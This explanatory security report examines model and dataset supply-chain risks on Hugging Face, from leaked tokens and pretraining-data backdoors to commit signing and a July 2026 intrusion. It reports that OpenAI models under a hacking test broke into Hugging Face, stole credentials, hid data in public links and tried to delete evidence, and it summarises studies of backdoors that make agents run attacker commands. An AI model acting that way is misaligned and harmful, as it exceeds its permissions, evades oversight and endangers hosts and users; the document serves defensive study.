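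If a dataset has 250 poisoned rows, they make up one in 4,000 rows when the dataset has one million rows, and one in 4 million when it has one billion. Someone who read 1,000 random rows would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned row in the smaller dataset and a 0.025% chance in the larger one.

These figures treat one row as one document, which is not always right. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 words and word fragments, while a row in a dataset of short reviews might contain 50. Poisoning 250 such rows might not have the same effect.

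The 250 figure isn't a general threshold either. Anthropic says the result applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an agent use its tools in ways the user doesn't see. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

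The clean examples taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, a tester could catch the backdoor without knowing the trigger. A thief would therefore have trouble hiding this kind of backdoor in a dataset of only a few hundred rows.

The poisoned share of the data does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The loss of quality, Δ, followed the formula Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted numbers that vary with the model's size and the length of training. If a were 1, for example, 250 bad rows among a billion would do a thousandth of the damage they would do among a million. This attacker would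 therefore have to alter much more of a large dataset than someone planting a backdoor, and the publisher would be more likely to notice.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Turning a raw language model into an assistant or agent takes further training, which could remove what an attacker planted. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic training of this kind, but the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the German-switching models on clean text.

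Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They replaced 0.1% of FineWeb, a collection of web text downloadable from the Hub, with poisoned documents and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the result. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

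The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software repair. Each included a remark that folders with a certain kind of name required downloading and running a script from the attacker's address. For 92.7% of user requests containing such a folder name, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was only 3.2% when the poisoned documents were written as sample conversations. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

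The 92.7% figure came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, about 500,000 documents, so it does not show that a few hundred documents can take over an agent. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a weaker trigger, a rare string of symbols, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 attempts at each. That trigger had reached only 10.5% on average with the full amount of poison. A run with 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so the low figures are too noisy to show how the effect depends on the number of documents. Hu and colleagues did not test the folder-name trigger with fewer documents.

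They also found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse after fine-tuning. They planted text that favored one company over a competitor, using pairs such as Citroën and Renault. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while the largest models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%.

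The two teams may have reached different results because they planted different behaviors. Clean training examples rarely mention a strange rule about folder names, so training on them does little to remove it. A preference between companies has no trigger and may be easier to change. Both teams trained models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear which result would hold for those.

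### Poisoning a dataset without a token

An attacker can also poison a dataset without a stolen token. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could do it by buying expired domain names. Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. If a domain on the list had expired, its new owner could put different images at the listed addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

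After researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets that an attacker could buy a website's domain name and change the images hosted there, six adopted a check based on hashes, short codes calculated from each file's contents. If an image has changed, its hash no longer matches the one in the dataset. This check protects less against a stolen write token, because a thief could also replace the hashes if the publisher keeps them in the same repository. The thief could also rewrite the captions, which someone who had only bought a domain name could not do.

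Graf and colleagues estimated how often poisoned text posted in public comment sections would reach a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. About 71.9% of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that dataset builders use. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 0.13% of pages would yield a poisoned document, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. An attacker with a stolen write token for the finished dataset could add 250 rows with any content they chose in one commit.

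### Loading scripts that ran on the user's computer

Some datasets need preparation before use, for example because their files are in an unusual format. Publishers used to handle this with a loading script, a Python file in the repository with the same name as the dataset. Hugging Face's datasets library ran this script by default when someone loaded the dataset, as Zhao and colleagues explain. A thief with write access could therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who loaded the dataset with the library, even if they never trained a model.

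Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious scripts among about 176,000 datasets in 2024, or roughly one in 20,000. The Hub has a viewer that displays a dataset's rows on its web page, but the site disabled it for datasets with scripts "because some people were abusing it", according to a reply on the site's behalf in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

Hugging Face's datasets library stopped running loading scripts in version 4.0.0 and now refuses to load a dataset that contains one. Users were reporting the resulting error to Hugging Face in July 2025. A thief who added a script today would mostly cause error messages, which would alert the publisher.

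People who use an older version are still at risk, and some have a reason to use one, because the change stopped several well-known datasets from loading, including GAIA, a test for AI assistants. In the thread *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc asked for a dataset version without a script and was told that nobody had yet had time to make one. In another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user suggested loading a converted copy of a dataset or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier.

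The converted copy is safer because it contains only data, although its users have to trust whoever made it. Going back to an old version of the datasets library also lets scripts from other datasets run. Some old versions require the user to set trust_remote_code first, but people who need a script will set it. The library had reached version 5.2.0 by November 2026, according to Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), so anyone still on version 3 is also missing more than a year of other fixes.

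### Data files that open other files

A data file can do harm without containing a program if it directs the software that opens it to other files. HDF5, a format for large collections of scientific data, lets a file list the locations of data stored in other files, which is useful for a laboratory that keeps its measurements separately. Software that opens the HDF5 file reads the data from those locations and presents it as part of the dataset.

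An attacker can give the location of a private file, such as one containing passwords, on the computer that will open the dataset. Heber (2026), executive director of the HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, confirmed that an AI agent used this feature in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. He stressed that HDF5 did not run any of the attacker's code and that the feature worked as documented.

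The harm such a file does depends on where its contents go. If a researcher opens it on a laptop, the researcher's private data may appear in the table, but the attacker learns nothing unless the researcher publishes the result. A website that opens strangers' files and displays their contents would give the private data straight to the attacker, as would a service that automatically converts datasets and posts the copies.

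A scanner that looks for malicious code would miss this attack because there is no code to find. For instance, Zhao and colleagues rated HDF5 a partial risk only because models stored in it can include functions.

Heber recommends that software for reading untrusted HDF5 files have access to as few other files as possible and refuse outside data unless necessary. He advises the same caution with links to other files and with plugins that the software loads while running. Hugging Face changed its own software after the intrusion, but the HDF5 library stayed the same, so other services that accept HDF5 files from strangers have to make their own changes.

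### How dangerous access to the 14 datasets was

Tokens in public code gave Lasso write access to 14 popular datasets. Lanyado wrote that this access "opens the door" to training data poisoning, and an attacker could indeed have added 250 or even 1,000 rows to each dataset in minutes. Lanyado also warned of "widespread consequences" for AI models, which would have depended on how people used the data.

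Lanyado gave the datasets' monthly downloads but not their names, and he did not investigate who trained models on them. Many of those downloads may come from students following a tutorial. Some popular datasets are used mainly to test finished models, and altering the answers in one of those would distort the models' scores without changing the models. So a little-known dataset that several companies use for fine-tuning could be a better target than a famous one that nobody trains on.

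People who had already downloaded a dataset would still have had clean copies, and programs pinned to an earlier commit would have kept loading the old data. Only those who downloaded the files between the edit and its discovery would have received the poisoned rows. Mixing the altered dataset into a larger collection would have protected them less than it might seem, because a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

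Developers often filter data before training, but common filters are poor at detecting poisoned examples. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran three published sets of poisoned examples and their clean originals through publicly available filters. The share that passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to programs collecting training data from the web. They found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code, but 93.6% of the code passed a filter that accepted 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of its text passed, depending on the filter. The rule that removed most of the text rejected genuine technical manuals even more often, so it was responding to the format rather than the errors.

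Such filters check properties like language, punctuation and repetition. They would probably remove most of the copies if a thief added the same row 250 times, but 250 different, plausible rows would have a good chance of passing. Companies may have better private filters, which Zhang and colleagues could not test.

An attacker could also have put a malicious loading script in each of the 14 repositories, a more immediate danger that Lanyado's post does not mention. In November 2023 the datasets library still ran loading scripts by default, so the script would have run on the computers of people who loaded the data with the library, before any filtering and even if they never trained a model. Monthly downloads are weak evidence of how many models an attacker could have poisoned, but better evidence of how many computers such a script could have reached.

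## How far a changed file would spread

Lasso wrote in the headline of its findings that the exposed tokens left "millions of Meta-Llama, Bloom, and Pythia users vulnerable". Lanyado bases the number on the "Millions of downloads" of the organizations' models. He doesn't count users or estimate how many would have received an altered file.

A leaked token harms those users only if every link in the following chain holds.

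| Link | What Lasso had in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The token works | Shown: the Hub accepted it |
| It can write to a popular repository | Largely shown, though the researchers changed no existing file |
| Users fetch the changed file | Assumed from download totals |
| The change takes effect on their machines | Assumed |
| Nobody notices in time | Assumed |

The headline is defensible if "vulnerable" means only that users relied on files a stranger could change. But Lanyado also writes that corrupted models "could affect millions of users", which is a claim about how far the changes could spread.

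### Why the newest file arrives by default

According to Hugging Face's download guide, programs load the latest version of the main branch by default, so a thief's commit reaches them without their owners doing anything.

The Python library stores downloaded files in a cache folder on the user's computer. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the library doesn't download a file again while the Hub's copy stays the same. If someone changes that copy and the program requests the latest version, the library downloads the new file and keeps the old one. The cache protects a user only if the program works offline. A server that already has the model in memory is also safe until it restarts.

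Pinning a program to a commit identifier gives better protection, because the program then loads the same files no matter what anyone pushes later. A tag such as v1.0 is weaker because someone with write access can move it to another commit. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security mistakes, has a rule called *B615* that flags downloads that name a tag as well as those that name no version.

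A correct pin may not cover every file. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a flaw in vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models on servers. Even if an operator specified a commit, vLLM might load custom code, GGUF files or some of the weights from the default version. A model's own Python files can also download more files. When Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on such code in the Hub's model repositories, it gave 3,803 warnings about unpinned downloads.

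Pinning can also preserve a bad file, because a developer who pins a model's current version during an attack keeps that version after the publisher repairs the repository.

### Mirrors, containers and derived copies

Some companies download models through a mirror, their own copy of outside repositories. A mirror that last copied the model before the attack protects everyone who uses it, but one that copies during the attack passes the bad file to the whole company and may continue to do so until its next update. Public sites also mirror each other. Siddiq and colleagues attribute a jump in the number of repositories on OpenCSG, another model-hosting site, to a 2024 feature for copying outside repositories in bulk.

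Most of the engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed train downloaded models further for their own tasks. A derived copy made before the attack keeps the old weights, but one made during it may carry the altered weights under a new name, and the publisher can't repair that copy.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured this kind of spread for 16,977 Hub models that a security scanner had flagged. Of these, 3,757 (22%) appeared in public code on GitHub and 657 in Spaces. Only 136 had been used as the base for fine-tuned models. There were 419 fine-tuned models in total, about half of them based on four popular models.

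One of those four, a sentiment analysis model, had more than 655,000 downloads. The 24 models derived from it had 11,925 in total, about 2% as many, so they would have added little to the number of people reached. They could still have kept an altered model in use for longer.

Only four of the 24 children had moved to Safetensors, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the others may have inherited the original's vulnerability. Those models inherited the risky pickle format, but not necessarily any malicious commands, because fine-tuning ends by saving a new file that would normally not contain commands hidden in the old one. A backdoor in the weights is more likely to survive fine-tuning.

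Software packages can also preserve a model. The same study found 185 packages, mostly container images, from projects that referred to flagged models. An image that includes the weights keeps that version until someone rebuilds it.

Developers may leave such copies in place for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. Developers added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 updates (14%), about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. They also tended to add models without removing old ones. A project with a bad copy stored inside it could therefore keep that copy through many releases, while a project that loads the model by name would get the repaired file the next time it ran.

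### How many projects pin a commit

Few public projects pin their models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular GitHub projects as they stood in February 2024 and found that 47 (12%) specified a model version. The share pinned to a commit is probably lower, because the study also counted tags and included models from another site, PyTorch Hub.

A stricter search gives a far lower figure. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel checked 1,668 GitHub repositories that use Hugging Face's libraries, counting tags as unsafe. They rated two as safe, 48 as partially safe and 1,618 as unsafe. Their headline figure is 99%, but 1,618 is 97% of the total.

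*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports missing version pins in only 72 of 200 projects (36%). This doesn't necessarily contradict either of the other results, because the sample includes projects that use commercial models such as OpenAI's over the internet. A project without a warning may not load anything from the Hub.

All of these studies count public projects, but the spread of a bad file depends on downloads. One company that starts a thousand servers a day can account for as many downloads as a thousand hobbyists, and its private code may follow stricter rules. The share of downloads that are pinned could therefore be well above or below 12%.

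### What the download counter counts

The Hub's download count measures file requests rather than users. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub chooses one or more files to represent each model, usually config.json, and adds a download whenever a program requests one of them. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it, so a program that only checks whether its saved copy is current can add to the count every time it starts.

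The Hub's download count can also be too low, because someone who fetches only the weights may never request the file that the Hub counts, as a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* points out. For GGUF models, every GGUF file counts, so a person who copies a repository with ten of them adds ten downloads.

Attackers can inflate the number as well, which HiddenLayer at first thought likely for the fake Privacy Filter.

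The Hub counts dataset downloads differently. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says the Hub now counts everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes as one download. Before September 2024, it counted each time a program called the loading function of the datasets library. Lanyado's figures for the 14 datasets date from that period, so they measure how often programs loaded the data rather than how many people loaded it.

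### Whether the change takes effect

A downloaded file does harm only if the user's setup allows it, such as by having trust_remote_code on or running an old version of PyTorch. Nguyen and colleagues looked for these conditions in public code that loads flagged models. They found 554 places where a program might trigger the flagged problem and judged that 553 lacked the relevant protection.

That result probably overstates the danger to people using current software. The researchers counted a program as unprotected if it did not explicitly set PyTorch to load only weights, but recent versions of PyTorch do this by default. Only 48 of the places they examined had trust_remote_code on.

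A software flaw can also suddenly increase the share of users at risk. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let an altered configuration file run commands without the user's permission. The flaw affected some installations of Transformers for about six months, until March 2026. During that time, an attacker with a write token could have run commands on the computers of people who had never agreed to run a model's code.

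### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a model gets 100,000 downloads a month, spread evenly over 30 days, and a bad file stays up for 48 hours. The model gets about 6,667 downloads in that time (100,000 × 2/30). If one in five of those downloads fetches the new file and meets the condition for harm, the file affects about 1,333 downloads.

To see the effect of pinning, suppose 12% of the downloads were pinned to an earlier commit. The other 88% fetched the new file, and about 23% of those met the condition for harm, or one in five of all downloads. The table keeps the 23% fixed and changes the other two numbers.

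| Time until removal | Affected if 12% are pinned | Affected if 50% are pinned | Affected if 90% are pinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 167 | 95 | 19 |
| 48 hours | 1,333 | 758 | 152 |
| 7 days | 4,667 | 2,652 | 530 |
| 90 days | 60,000 | 34,091 | 6,818 |

Raising the pinned share of downloads from 12% to 50% reduces the number affected by 43%, about as much as removing the file after 27 hours instead of 48. But detection time can vary much more. Increasing it from 6 hours to 90 days multiplies the number affected by 360, whereas lowering the pinned share from 90% to 12% multiplies it by about nine. If the file stayed up for 90 days, 98% of downloads would have to be pinned to keep the number affected at 1,333.

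This comparison assumes that every download comes from a different machine. Suppose instead that the 100,000 downloads come from 3,333 machines that each load the model once a day. The bad file would affect 667 machines on the first day and no more after that, even if it stayed up for 90 days. Pinning would matter more than detection time, unless the publisher noticed within hours. Most popular models probably have a mix of regular and new users, which puts them between these two cases.

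Lasso's headline refers to "millions" of users. If one in five downloads leads to harm, as in the example, harming even one million users would take five million downloads, all by different people, before anyone removes the file. A model with five million downloads a month would have to stay altered for a whole month. Lasso's evidence does not rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it.

### Valuable victims and slow discovery

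Lasso's alarm is defensible even without the download count, because an attacker may need only one victim. For example, one altered file downloaded to a bank server that holds the password to customer records could do more damage than a thousand downloaded to students' laptops.

Victims would also be hard to find afterward. Hugging Face's download statistics for organizations show how much data each member fetched, but not which repositories or versions. A company would have to search the cache on each machine, where Hugging Face's library stores each version it downloads in a folder named after its commit.

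Altered weights might also go unnoticed for months, since a backdoor leaves ordinary behavior unchanged and a new weight file is not suspicious in itself. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that weight files had changed in about a third of 52,227 models, but code files in only 1.6%. Users are unlikely to catch the substitution, since Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of developers' code checking a model's origin or integrity before loading it.

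Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX agent's models and the poisoned chat templates within days, but those files came from unknown accounts and contained recognizable commands. A backdoor in a trusted publisher's weights would have neither warning sign and would probably last longer, so the table's 90-day row is more realistic for it than the 48-hour row.

But a backdoor that stays hidden because its trigger is rare also harms fewer people. If only one in 1,000 of those who fetched the file used the trigger, the 90-day total with 12% pinned would fall from 60,000 to 264. The attacker could raise that number by placing the trigger where many people's models would process it, such as on a popular web page. A targeted attack may need far fewer than 264 victims.

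## Revoking a leaked token and checking what it was used for

A leaked token keeps working until its owner revokes it, so the owner should do that before investigating who used it. The owner should then replace every other credential the token could have exposed and disable the old ones. The investigation comes last because it can take weeks and may never give a complete answer.

### Ways to revoke a token

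The owner can delete or refresh a leaked token in the account's settings. A screenshot of the token's permissions will help the owner work out later what a thief could have reached.

Anyone else who finds the token can submit it to the Hub's public revocation endpoint, a web address that accepts requests from programs. According to Hugging Face, one request can contain several tokens. Each one that matches an existing token stops working immediately, and the company emails its owner. A finder who sends the request from a command line should load the token from a file or an environment variable, because a token typed into the command may stay in the computer's command history.

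The endpoint always returns "202 Accepted", a standard web response meaning that the server has received the request, but which does not indicate the result. The finder gets this reply for a working token, one that no longer works or a made-up string. If the replies differed, someone could submit strings to learn which were real tokens.

This secrecy protects little, since anyone with a complete token can already test it with a "whoami" request. It also keeps finders from noticing copying errors, because a token missing its last character gets the same reply as a correct one. A finder who is unsure can submit the token again, since repeat requests do no harm and the owner gets only one email. The owner can confirm the revocation by checking that the Hub rejects the old token.

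Organizations on paid plans can also block a member's token, but only from their own repositories.

| Method | Who can use it | Where the token stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or refresh it in the account settings | The token's owner | Everywhere |
| Submit it to the public endpoint | Anyone who has the full token | Everywhere |
| Revoke it for an organization | An admin of an organization on the Enterprise plan | In that organization, permanently |
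| Deny it | An admin on the Team or Enterprise plan, if the organization requires approval for tokens | In that organization, until an admin approves it |

A hypothetical user owns 5 repositories, has the write role in an organization with 40, and has the read role in another with 25. If the first organization revokes the user's classic write token, a thief can no longer use it on those 40 repositories but can still change the user's own 5 and read the other 25. An admin who has the full token should therefore submit it to the public endpoint.

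An organization's admin can revoke a member's token without having the token itself. This helps when, for example, an employee reports a stolen laptop but doesn't know which tokens were on it. Hugging Face gives admins a list of the tokens that can access the organization, where they can revoke any member's token. The employee still has to delete those tokens to protect everything outside the organization.

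### Replacing the other credentials within reach

Before the owner revoked the token, a thief may have used it to collect other credentials. A read token gives access to private repositories, where a settings file may contain a database password. A token with write access to a Space can expose the Space's secrets. The owner should rotate every credential the token could have exposed, even without signs of theft, and then consider what each one could access, since a cloud key may give access to a storage folder full of other keys.

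Rotating only the credentials that appear in the logs can leave other leaked credentials working. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the intruder had encoded its traffic. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article on an IT company's site, reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets. Investigators found the rest after they reproduced the encoding.

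Some credentials can also create new ones. The July intruder obtained a key that Hugging Face's internal systems used to sign identity tokens, and used it to make valid tokens. Revoking those tokens one by one would not have kept the intruder out while the signing key still worked.

A thief can also set up access that doesn't depend on the original token. If the token belonged to an organization's admin, the thief might have added an accomplice as a member, and the accomplice would keep access after the token was revoked. The organization should check its member list, pending invitations and scheduled jobs before it considers the thief locked out.

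### Checking the commit history

The commit history is the easiest record to check, because anyone who can read a repository can see it. The publisher should look at every commit made since the token was first exposed, including those on branches other than main. If a lab discovers on November 20 that an employee posted a write token in a public script on June 3, it has 170 days of commits to check.

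Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who may push to a repository but doesn't verify the author named in a commit. A thief with one maintainer's token can therefore put another maintainer's name on a commit, and a search for unfamiliar names would miss it. The lab should ask each named author to confirm their commits, ideally by showing the work behind them.

A thief who rewrites the history can defeat this check. Say the lab's main branch ends with commit C. In August the thief adds commit D, which contains a poisoned chat template, and three days later moves the branch back to C. In November the history looks normal and every file is the one the lab uploaded, but every program that fetched the newest version during those three days received D.

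Copies of D may survive in the caches on users' computers, in folders named after their commits. The lab can ask its larger users for those folder names. If a name is missing from the repository's history, someone rewrote the history, though it may have been a maintainer removing a leaked password. Hugging Face may also have a server record of the push.

If the lab confirms that D was malicious, it should publish the commit's identifier along with the dates. Users can then search their machines for the identifier, even if they never read the lab's model page.

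### Comparing files with older copies

If two copies of a model have matching hashes, their files match too, so a publisher can compare them without understanding the billions of numbers inside. The comparison requires a baseline of files or hashes saved before the exposure began and kept somewhere the token did not give access to.

The lab in the example needs a baseline from before June 3, such as a backup from May 30. A backup from September might contain the thief's version, in which case the hashes would match and the lab would wrongly conclude that nobody had changed anything. The hash that the Hub displays for a large file can't serve as a baseline either, because it is the hash of the current file.

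Publishers often have a baseline for only some of their files. The lab may keep the weights on its training server but have edited the configuration and chat template directly on the Hub. It could then prove the integrity of the weights but not of the template, which is far easier to poison.

An older copy from a company's mirror or a user's computer can fill the gap if the lab can trust it. Git calculates a commit identifier from the repository's contents and its earlier commits, so changing an old file produces a different identifier. If someone's program has pinned the model to a commit since May, the lab can use that commit's identifier to check whether an old copy is genuine.

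A matching hash shows only that the files are the same now. It would not reveal commit D, which was gone before anyone checked.

### What the audit log records

Organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans also have an audit log. According to Hugging Face's *Audit Logs*, each entry lists the person, the action, the time, a location and an anonymized IP address. An admin can download the whole log and search it for actions at odd hours or from unexpected countries.

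The log covers administrative changes, such as creating, deleting or moving a repository, making it public or private, changing a member's role, and adding or removing a Space secret. It also records permanent deletions of large files, which a thief might use to remove evidence. The list of events does not include commits, pushes or downloads.

The current list of logged events would cover only some of what Lasso did in 2023. Meta's log would show that someone had created the "test" repository, but Microsoft's would not show that the researchers had downloaded its private model. If Lasso had altered Llama 2, Meta would have had to find the change in the model's commit history. The log also shows when someone replaces a Space secret, but not when someone pushes code that copies the secret elsewhere.

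Personal accounts and organizations on the free plan have no audit log. Misuse of a leaked read token is the hardest to trace, because reading leaves no commit or audit entry. Only Hugging Face's request records could show whether a thief copied a private model. Unless the company can supply them, the token's owner should assume that a thief may have copied everything the token could read.

### Signed commits

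A maintainer can prove authorship of a commit by signing it with a private key, a secret file that normally stays on the maintainer's computer. The Hub marks the commit "Verified" if the signature matches a public key in the maintainer's account. An access token doesn't include the private key, so a thief's unsigned commit would stand out in a repository where every maintainer always signs.

Hardly any repositories met that condition in August 2022. Jiang and colleagues examined a snapshot of 63,182 model repositories from that month and found signed commits in 132 (0.21%). Of the organizations whose identity Hugging Face had verified, only two had any such repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) later found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing. In contrast, Maven Central, a library of Java software, has required signatures since 2005.

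More recent counts cover source code on other sites, not the Hub's models. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports correct signatures on 33.27% of 869,437 commits, but on 9.65% when commits from bots and edits on GitHub's website are excluded. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) reports signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits.

The 2026 count includes any commit with a signature, while the 9.65% figure leaves out bots and website edits and requires the signature to be correct, so the two don't show that signing rose from 10% to 18% in a year. Even at the higher rate, more than four in five commits have no signature, so a missing signature is usually no reason for suspicion.

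GitHub signs edits made through its website with its own key. The resulting badge proves that an edit went through the site, but not that the account's owner made it, because an intruder in the account would get the same badge. An investigator should therefore check whose key signed a commit before treating the signature as proof of authorship.

Checking the GPG key outside the Hub may be difficult. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an older thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user found that the Hub did not publish its users' public keys, so Git on the user's computer could give a different result from the website. A maintainer can solve this by publishing the key elsewhere, which also lets people check a signature if they no longer trust the Hub.

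### Signed models

Model signing covers the finished files rather than the commits. A program hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. A downloader's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

If a thief alters the chat template, its hash no longer matches the manifest. The thief can edit the manifest to match, but can't sign the new version as the publisher. An old signed manifest is also a good baseline for the publisher, even if the copy comes from a stranger's computer, because nobody else could have forged it.

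In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free program for signing models of any format and size, published through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. That June, OpenSSF (2025) presented the underlying standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, and planned to let publishers add details such as the sources of the training data. These details could help users find models trained on a tampered dataset, which a signature on the weights alone cannot do.

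NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle have built in the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. A publisher on the Hub can still sign a model and upload the signature with it, but this protects only downloaders who know to check the signature.

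*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance that the industry group Coalition for Secure AI posted on its site in March 2026, covers the people who use models as well as those who produce them. Both have to take part, because if a thief replaces the original files and deletes their signature, a program that doesn't require a signature will still load the replacements.

The downloader also has to know whose signature to expect. According to OpenSSF, the program accepts several kinds of key, including self-signed certificates, so a thief could sign an altered model with a new certificate. The signature would be valid but would come from the wrong signer.

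A thief can also put back an old version that the publisher signed before discovering a flaw in it. The signature would still be valid, so the downloader has to check the version as well. If the publisher keeps the signing key on the same server as the access token, someone who breaks into that server can take both. OpenSSF (2026), an interview with Maruseac, introduces the problem that signing addresses as tampering between training and deployment. Signing doesn't reveal a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned data, because the backdoor was already there when the publisher signed the model.

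### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability carried out the July intrusion. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between July 9 and 13. The Decoder reports that all of these took place over roughly two and a half days, but that was only the time the models spent inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach dates their entry into those systems to July 11 in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and noze's daily figures put 12,699 of the actions on or after that day.

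The models first used a malicious data file to read secrets and tokens from the environment of a program that processes datasets. They then collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and internal server clusters. One stolen credential gave them administrator access to several clusters because its account was misconfigured. They also read one stored object that contained 136 keys, but Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its credential stores.

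Hugging Face revoked and rotated the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

On September 25, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported that anyone could still read copies of the Hugging Face keys in data the models had hidden in public web links. The researchers had decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data from these links. Hugging Face had not known about this collection, but it recognized the contents as copies of material it already had. It confirmed that it had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked.

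The effect on hosted content was much smaller. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's summary, according to which the models accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the hacking test. noze describes them as containing the test's solutions, but Dubach notes that Hugging Face later withdrew similarly firm wording. Besides these datasets, the models read an internal database and some of Hugging Face's source code.

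The models passed data to each other through their own public datasets on the Hub, and they hid some of it in commits and branches. So the intruder added material to the site. Hugging Face's finding of no tampering applies to other people's models, datasets and Spaces.

### How strong the finding of no tampering is

Hugging Face's best evidence concerns its published software. The models had obtained write access to some of the company's source code and opened a pull request to test the build system. Hugging Face searched for unauthorized commits, branches and changes to its automated workflows and found none. It also checked the hashes of its published packages and container images, and they matched the expected values.

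The company first reported "no evidence of tampering" with the Hub's public repositories, and on July 27 it stated more firmly that no others were affected. The reconstruction supports this, because the investigators could follow where the models went and what they were looking for. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, as saying that the models made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder looking for test answers also had little reason to alter other users' models.

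But neither statement describes a comparison of the Hub's millions of repositories with older copies. The 17,600 actions are the ones Hugging Face could recover, and Swarm traces found that the models had tried to delete evidence of their work. noze adds that the account comes from the victim and that no outside investigation had confirmed it. This evidence makes widespread tampering seem very unlikely, but it can't rule out every small change.

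Hugging Face's disclosures about the 2024 and 2026 intrusions compare as follows.

| Question | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How did the intruder get in? | Not disclosed | Through two flaws in the processing of datasets |
| Which credentials did it reach? | Possibly some Space secrets, number not given | Several kinds, including an object with 136 keys |
| How long was it inside? | Not disclosed | About two and a half days |
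| Who was responsible? | Not disclosed | OpenAI models |
| Did it reach customers' repositories? | Not disclosed | It accessed five datasets |
| Did the company check its published software? | Not disclosed | Yes, the hashes matched |

Timing explains part of the difference. The notice of July 16, 2026 also omitted how many credentials the intruder had taken, and Hugging Face was still working out whether customers' data was affected. Most of the 2026 answers come from the later reconstruction, which the company corrected when new facts emerged.

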